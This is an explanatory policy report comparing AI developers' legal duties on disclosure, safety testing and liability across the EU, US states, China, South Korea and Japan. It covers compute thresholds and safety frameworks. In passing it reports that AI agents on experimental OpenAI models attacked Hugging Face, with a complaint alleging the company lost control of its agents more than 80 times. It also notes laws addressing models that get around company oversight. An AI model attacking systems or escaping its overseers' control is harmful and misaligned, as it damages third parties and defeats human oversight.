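# Disclosure, Safety Testing and Liability Duties for AI Developers: How National Laws Design Them and What They Do

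## The three kinds of duty and the laws that impose them

Governments use three main legal tools to make the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) manage its risks. A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public or an authority what it knows about its system and what it is doing about the dangers. A testing duty requires someone to examine the system and find out what it can do. Liability requires a company to pay for harm its system has caused. Many of these laws also distinguish the developer, which trains a model, from the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and runs ChatGPT on them.

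To see how the tools differ, suppose a developer trains a model that writes good computer code. A software firm, the deployer, builds a programming assistant on it, and a criminal uses the assistant to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital cancels operations, and patients come to harm.

A disclosure duty falls on the developer and mostly applies before any harm occurs. The developer publishes how it checks its models for hacking ability and which safeguards it uses, then reports the results of those checks when it releases a model. Some disclosure comes later, such as when a developer must report a serious incident to the government. In both cases, the developer has to disclose only what it already knows. If nobody at the company checked whether the model could get into a hospital network, the developer can report only that nobody checked.

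Safety testing produces information that nobody had before. For example, the developer's own staff, a government institute or an outside firm might have the model attack a mock hospital network before release, with its safeguards on and then off, to see how far it gets. The testers need access to the model, people who know how to attack networks and, if a decision will depend on the result, a pass mark. An auditor, by contrast, checks whether the developer did what the law or its own published plan requires, and needs the company's records more than the model. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every hacking test it had promised, even if the tests were poor.

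Liability applies after the harm has happened. The hospital or its patients sue, and the court examines one event: what the assistant told the criminal, whether the break-in would have failed without it and, under many rules, whether the companies took reasonable care. Nobody has to predict the harm in advance, but the companies hold most of the evidence, such as chat logs and internal test results, and it is far from obvious how to divide the damages among the criminal, the deployer and the developer. Liability can still change what developers do before release, because a developer that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to look for the problem early, without a regulator telling it which tests to run.

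One reason to impose duties by law is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety practices and testing before release. Another reason is that developers do not bear all of the harm. A company that delays a release by a month to improve its safeguards bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to hospitals and patients it will never deal with. Companies do take some precautions voluntarily, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which rules that come too early may lock in measures that do not work,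 but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

### The laws

These are the main laws and codes, with their status in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Date and status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Became law in 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Documentation; for the most powerful models also testing, risk assessment and incident reports |
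| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Out since July 2025; voluntary | A detailed way of showing compliance with the Act |
| EU revised Product Liability Directive | In force since December 2024; national laws due by December 9, 2026 | Compensation for harm from defective products, which now include software |
| California's SB 53 | Became law in September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework and following it; reports on new models; incident reports |
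| New York's RAISE Act | Became law in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework; incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Became law in July 2026; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for public services able to sway opinion; labels on generated content |
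| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Became law in January 2025; in force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and management for the largest models; telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Became law in mid-2025; fully in force since September 2025 | Cooperation with government policy, without penalties |

The Product Liability Directive is the only entry whose main purpose is to compensate people for harm. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone harmed by a model a new right to sue, so a hospital in California or New York would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Unlike the American laws, China's measures regulate whoever offers a service to the public, even if that company did not train a model itself.

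The three American state laws have a common core. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and finds four elements in all of them: developers write a safety framework (an account of how they assess and limit severe risks), publish it, assess each model's risks and take steps to reduce them. According to the paper, the most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that stayed close to what companies already did became law.

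No federal statute in the United States imposes comparable duties on developers. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able in April 2026 to find thousands of software flaws on its own, the White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release. The order that followed in June made participation voluntary, according to CSIS. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

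The United Kingdom has no general AI statute either. Its AI Security Institute runs some of the most thorough tests anywhere, including tests for hacking ability. But the institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models companies choose to submit (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

### California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53

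California first tried to impose all three kinds of duty in one bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused in certain ways, or comparably grave harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every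 year.

The state Attorney General could have enforced these duties by suing developers whose models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill for legislators, puts the penalty at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence and 30 percent for a repeat, plus possible damages.

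Supporters presented the bill as modest. In ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener calls it a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised to do. That is a good argument for the safety protocol but a weaker one for the penalties, which went well beyond a promise to manage risks. Supporters also argued that if Congress would not set limits on AI, California should.

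Critics objected to the new liability and to other rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer report concerns that the shutdown rule would hurt open-source development, where anyone can download and run a model. Another rule required cloud companies to check on customers who bought enough computing power to train a large model, which critics considered surveillance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that it might have to act alone, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that because the bill selected models by size and cost, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and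 so put strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. Finally, he thought the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, calls the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Newsom and the sponsors both cited the fact that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies are in California. Newsom then said he took seriously the responsibility to regulate the industry, while the sponsors used the figure to explain why the veto mattered beyond the state.

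Newsom had meanwhile asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on how the state should govern the technology. Their group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill, but it recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems under clear standards, and others would get the means to check it, including protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. One precedent it cites is the tobacco industry, which withheld from the public what it knew about the link between smoking and cancer.

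Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put this advice into law, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law does not set a required level of safety for models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a response to the evidence dilemma. In its account, companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, which can inform stricter rules later.

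The legislature weakened the verifying half of the formula more than the trusting half. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes made to meet opposition. Independent audits, due to start in 2030, were removed. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the ban on misleading statements gained an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally; the state receives confidential summaries instead. Verification now relies mostly on whistleblower protection, incident reports and penalties for false statements. New York also dropped outside checks from the RAISE Act before it became law, but Illinois then made audits compulsory.

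SB 53 differs from the vetoed SB 1047 mainly in what developers have to do and how much they risk paying. It does little to address the objections in the veto message. SB 53 still selects models by computing power and reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue, so it is at least as likely to overlook small, dangerous models. It gives no more weight than SB 1047 did to where a system is used. Its computing threshold is also harder to update. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the threshold by regulation, but under SB 53 a department can only advise the legislature to revise it.

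SB 53 covers cyberattacks more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 counted a sufficiently damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm even when the model only gave a human attacker precise instructions. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal follows a model's advice to break into a hospital's systems, the attack falls outside that part of SB 53's definition, however much damage it does.

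### How common each duty is

The best count of such rules elsewhere comes from Schwab and colleagues, who searched the laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions up to July 30, 2026. They left out the United States and China and covered only jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own. They found 382 provisions that bear on general-purpose AI. Only 85 of them (22 percent) are in binding law, and more than half of those 85 come from the EU and Brazil.

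Many legal provisions address testing, but few require it. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims about them in sixteen jurisdictions, and 90 of the 136 provide for self-assessment. Six are binding. Four of these six require anyone to carry out an evaluation, and at most two apply to the company that built the model. One of the two is in the EU AI Act. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the paper treats inconsistently. The paper's chapter on evaluation counts the article as a binding duty on developers, but its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one.

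Disclosure is harder to measure with this data, because the mapping has no category for duties to publish safety frameworks, like the one in California. It does cover duties to report to authorities. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Fewer than one in four of the provisions that call for a risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

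The count includes no liability duties, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. General laws on negligence and defective products can apply to AI without mentioning it, so a search for AI provisions would miss them.

The figures have limits even for the duties they cover. The researchers acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps make the EU look the most complete. They also coded only what the texts require, and practice can be stricter. For example, Japan has no binding provision in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told them that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

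## Which developers and models the laws cover

These laws use four tests to decide whether a company has duties: how much computation went into training its model, how much revenue it has, whether the system is used in a sensitive area such as hiring or medicine, and whether the company offers a service to the public. The three American states use the computation and revenue tests, while China uses the public service test. The EU and South Korea combine a computation threshold with a list of sensitive uses. Japan and the United Kingdom impose no binding duties on developers of general-purpose models.

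| Law | What brings a model or company in | Research | Open-weight models | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, 10^25 for those with systemic risk; separately, "high-risk" uses | Exempt until the model goes on the market | Exempt from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk | No revenue test |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | No exemption | No exemption | Lighter duties |
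| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Exempts academic research at New York universities, and the Empire AI consortium | No exemption | Lighter duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | No exemption | No exemption | Lighter duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | "High-impact" uses; 10^26 operations for safety duties | No specific exemption | No specific exemption | No specific exemption |
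| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Exempt if the public cannot use the system | No specific exemption | No specific exemption |

### The four tests

The computing tests count the additions and multiplications that computers perform during training. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 of these operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) has systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts, use the lower EU figure of 10^23 to identify general-purpose models. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more operations than that and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative, so a model that took 10^24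 operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model that took fewer than 10^23 can be.

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and then distinguish developers by size. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Only large developers have to write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic facts about them, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so the states have little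 means of enforcing the duties on smaller ones.

The revenue test keeps costs off start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train one of the largest models in the world and escape the main duties. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need another law. The first version of New York's Act would have covered such a laboratory. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amended Act uses a revenue threshold instead.

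The sensitive-use test depends on how a system is used, regardless of the model's size. The EU's high-risk list includes systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, so a firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a small model has duties. Most of these duties fall on whoever builds the system, and the model's developer has separate ones. A 2026 amendment, explained in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the start dates of the high-risk rules. South Korea's high-impact list is similar and includes energy, drinking water, medical care, hiring and lending. This approach addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where people used a system. It does much less about the risk that a general chatbot could help someone make a weapon, because that risk falls outside the listed sectors.

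China has the simplest test, which is whether generative AI is offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company that offers a small public chatbot can therefore have duties that a company using a very large model internally does not.

Only the EU makes special provision for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Their developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, the model's licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Licences that allow only research use, or that require extra permission above a certain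 number of users, do not qualify. The developer also cannot make money from access to the model, even through advertisements on the only site that hosts it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Counting the computation

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the operations in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, also called weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P is the number of active parameters.

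Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the EU threshold but 10 percent below the American one. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behavior more likely, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the model is now a frontier model in all three states.

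A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Using the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, half of which is reached), the first run in the example would take 20,000 chips about fifteen weeks. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, a margin larger than the difference in compute between the model before and after its reinforcement learning. The American laws don't prescribe a method or a margin of error.

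They do count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" towards the total. The EU's count also includes the computation a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The EU excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

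Suppose one company publishes a model's weights after training it with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original computation, which in this case is 3 × 10^25 operations. The second company stays below that threshold, and the first remains responsible for its original model. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations. The two companies passed that threshold only in combination, so on a natural reading the finished model has no frontier developer.

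### For and against computing thresholds

The main advantage of a threshold based on training computation is that developers can estimate the figure before training, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable, although the Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

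The number of operations used to train a model is much harder for an outsider to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 public models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Many developers do not publish the inputs for the formula, so Epoch AI often estimated the total from test scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put the example model anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A regulator without access to a developer's records mostly has to rely on the total the developer reports.

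The more serious objection is that a computation threshold can miss capable models. By DeepSeek's published figures, its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3, and in early 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, adds to the problem because the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability, but its total excludes the computation used to train the larger one. Reasoning models like R1 and o1 also do better when they use more computation on each answer, which no training threshold counts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, probably fall below 10^25.

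The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq. The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that provision and keeps only the 10^26 test.

The EU lets a regulator make exceptions to the threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size and the quality of its data. A developer above the threshold can argue, for example with test results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot cite its safeguards, because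 the Commission holds that a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs managing. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. In the United States, the voluntary federal scheme of 2026 comes closest to designation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the order behind it sets no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models.

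I think the state laws should not have left out designation, because it is the only one of these options that can cover a small but dangerous model.

 Raising or lowering the number cannot do that, because efficient models and ordinary ones can sit at the same level of computation.

The thresholds have also been slow to change. The Commission can change the EU figure without new legislation, but its *Article 51* page, with the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, still gives 10^25. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. One such firm is France's Mistral, whose Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, which is above the EU threshold. Schwab and colleagues find that Mistral had not trained a model above California's threshold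 by July 2026. In New York, the office that runs the RAISE Act can write rules to implement it and recommend changes, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute.

### How many models pass each line

The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a different method and projects 45 to 148 models over 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 over 10^25.

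Both projections date from the spring of 2025 and are probably too low. They use a database of notable public models, which omits models that companies never disclosed, and Epoch AI counts a model and its later-trained variants as one. Even so, a threshold that covered only one model in early 2025 may cover hundreds within five years. The number of companies covered will grow more slowly, since one developer can train many models. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that register, which should make clear which companies they are.

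### When the duties begin

Some duties apply from the training stage. The EU requires early notification, and New York forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts. The bill text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule from January 2027 but requires safety frameworks only from 2028.

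A developer must publish the transparency report when it releases a model. In the three states, releasing a model means making it available to others, but giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate it does not count. A company that keeps a model for its own use therefore never has to publish a report on it.

A large developer must still send the state its confidential summaries and cover the risks of internal use in its safety framework, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also report incidents involving frontier models whether or not the public can use the models, which matters because the Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased one. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such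 limit. The RAISE Act therefore would not cover a model that a company trains and runs entirely outside New York and never releases.

EU duties depend on putting a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. But a developer that intends to put a model on the market must assess its risks from the start of the main training run. Internal use can also count as putting a model on the market if the use is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that runs a company's customer service would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that writes the code for the company's products would qualify. A model used only for research seems not to. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

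South Korea's law defines AI businesses as those that provide AI, or products and services built on it, so, like China's rules, it appears not to cover a model that a company uses only internally.

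## What developers must publish about capabilities and risks

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains SB 53's two main publication duties, the safety framework and the transparency report.

### The safety framework

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
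3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
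8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running the internal governance that puts all of this into practice
10. managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The word "approaches" gives a company wide discretion. For example, it must describe its approach to outside assessment, but nothing in the section requires it to hire an assessor. It also chooses the thresholds it must have. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any specific test. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts included a duty to disclose testing, but the legislature removed it.

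The framework has legal force because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. If the company breaks a commitment in its framework, the state can seek a penalty. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days after the change. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

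### Release reports, redactions and false statements

A company must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which together tell readers little about the model's dangers. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all of this in a system card, which many developers already published with new models before the law required a report.

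Developers can redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer would have to summarise the result but could leave out how to make it. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance, so the unredacted version is mainly useful to later investigators.

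California also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim gets no protection. But a vaguely worded framework makes the exemption easier to use, because a company that claims to comply can argue that its lenient reading was reasonable.

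Developers can also be sued under older laws for misleading safety claims. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI that November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test such models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

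New York's publication duties are nearly identical to California's. Its RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they "handle" the ten matters instead of how they "approach" them, which Gluck thinks may make no practical difference. It also leaves out California's line encouraging companies to match industry best practice. Large developers in New York must renew their registration statement every two years, and privately held ones must list anyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company. Illinois differs more because its safety framework duties start later and it requires yearly audits.

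### Public and confidential disclosure

California relies mainly on publication, while the EU has developers give more of the detail to a regulator. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these rules, can request. Developers who follow the Code of Practice and whose models have systemic risk also send the office a report explaining each model's risks and why they are acceptable. The public sees only a summary of the training data and perhaps a shortened version of the developer's safety framework.

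| Document | Who gets it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety frameworks and transparency reports | Anyone | Compare a company's promises with its conduct |
| California's internal-use summaries | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Learn about risks from models the public cannot see |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office on request; a separate version goes to companies that build on the model | Check compliance, or decide whether a model suits a product |
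| EU model reports | The AI Office | Question the case for releasing a model |
| EU training-data summaries | Anyone | Look for signs that a developer used their copyrighted work |

A confidential report can include details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and the regulator can ask follow-up questions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator read it. Anyone can find a mistake in a public report, but the company decides how much to reveal and does not have to answer questions.

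California's confidential reporting requirement is narrow. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The section doesn't give the office a right to the full assessment. According to the California Attorney General's complaint in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, even an investigator with subpoena power struggled to get details that a summary could easily leave out.

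Developers must also keep the European reports current. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and the EU Code, OpenAI commits to updating a model report when it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether an update is due. It will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. SB 53, by contrast, requires a new transparency report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

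### Would developers publish this anyway?

According to a standard economic argument, good companies will disclose without a law because customers assume the worst about a company that stays silent. Suppose ten developers have safety scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and customers will pay more for a safer model. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average score, 55, so any developer above 55 gains by publishing. Once those five have published, the average of the silent developers falls to 30, so the developers with 40 and 50 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer is silent and customers can infer its score.

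The argument holds only if customers care about the thing disclosed, know that the company has the information, understand it and can trust it. Publishing must also be cheap. If it costs the equivalent of 12 points in the example, the process stops early, and the developers with 10, 20 and 30, which the public most needs to hear about, all stay silent.

All of these conditions are doubtful for severe AI risks. A firm that buys a coding model cares whether the code works, and it would bear only a tiny share of the harm if someone else used the same model to attack a power grid. A developer may be silent about a risk either because it found something bad or because nobody looked. Customers can't rerun most of the tests. Publication can also hurt the developer by revealing trade secrets or giving evidence to someone who later sues.

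The best data on voluntary disclosure fit these doubts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and the use and effects of their models. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. If silence were as damaging as the argument assumes, the companies scoring around 15 should have been disclosing more over time.

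The two average scores behind this fall are not fully comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Some companies' scores still fell sharply, with Meta's dropping from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

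Public pressure has some effect. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve did, although some already had one. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six others that made the promise and did not keep it, including Mistral and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework. A legal duty is most useful for companies like these, but only if the law covers them.

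### Who reads the documents

A common objection to mandatory disclosure is that nobody reads it. Few people read the privacy policies they accept, and even fewer will read a technical account of how a company tests for biological weapons risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* credits SB 53 for the volume of disclosure, but finds nothing in the law to check that readers understand it. It also describes what companies must publish as "disclosure of intentions", which is not proof that a company can carry them out.

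The usual reply is that the documents are mainly for regulators, researchers and journalists, who read them and tell ordinary users what matters. There is good evidence that this happens. Stelling and colleagues read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words explaining the scores they gave. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has repeatedly compared OpenAI's promises with its model releases, and *Fortune* has reported the results.

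Still, expert readers can check only what a company publishes, so this reply answers the complaint that documents go unread much better than the complaint that they go unverified. If a company claims its model passed a test, a journalist can't tell whether the test was any good. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and so depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

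### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero meant the company had not mentioned the subject, and 50 meant a decent account with important gaps. Wording such as "we will" usually earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

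The criteria fall into four groups, each of which counts for a quarter of the total score. Anthropic, for instance, scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, which averages to 34 percent.

| Group | Median company | Best company | Best practices of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
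| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The right-hand column shows that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score three times the median. The obstacle to better governance in particular does not seem to be technical, since one company or another has already adopted most of what the researchers wanted.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but none reached 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Almost none described how they would find kinds of risk they had not already listed. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

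The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only what companies wrote, so a company could score well on promises it did not keep, or badly because it left good practices out of its document. They also checked whether a company had set a threshold, but not whether the threshold was sensible. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24 percent.

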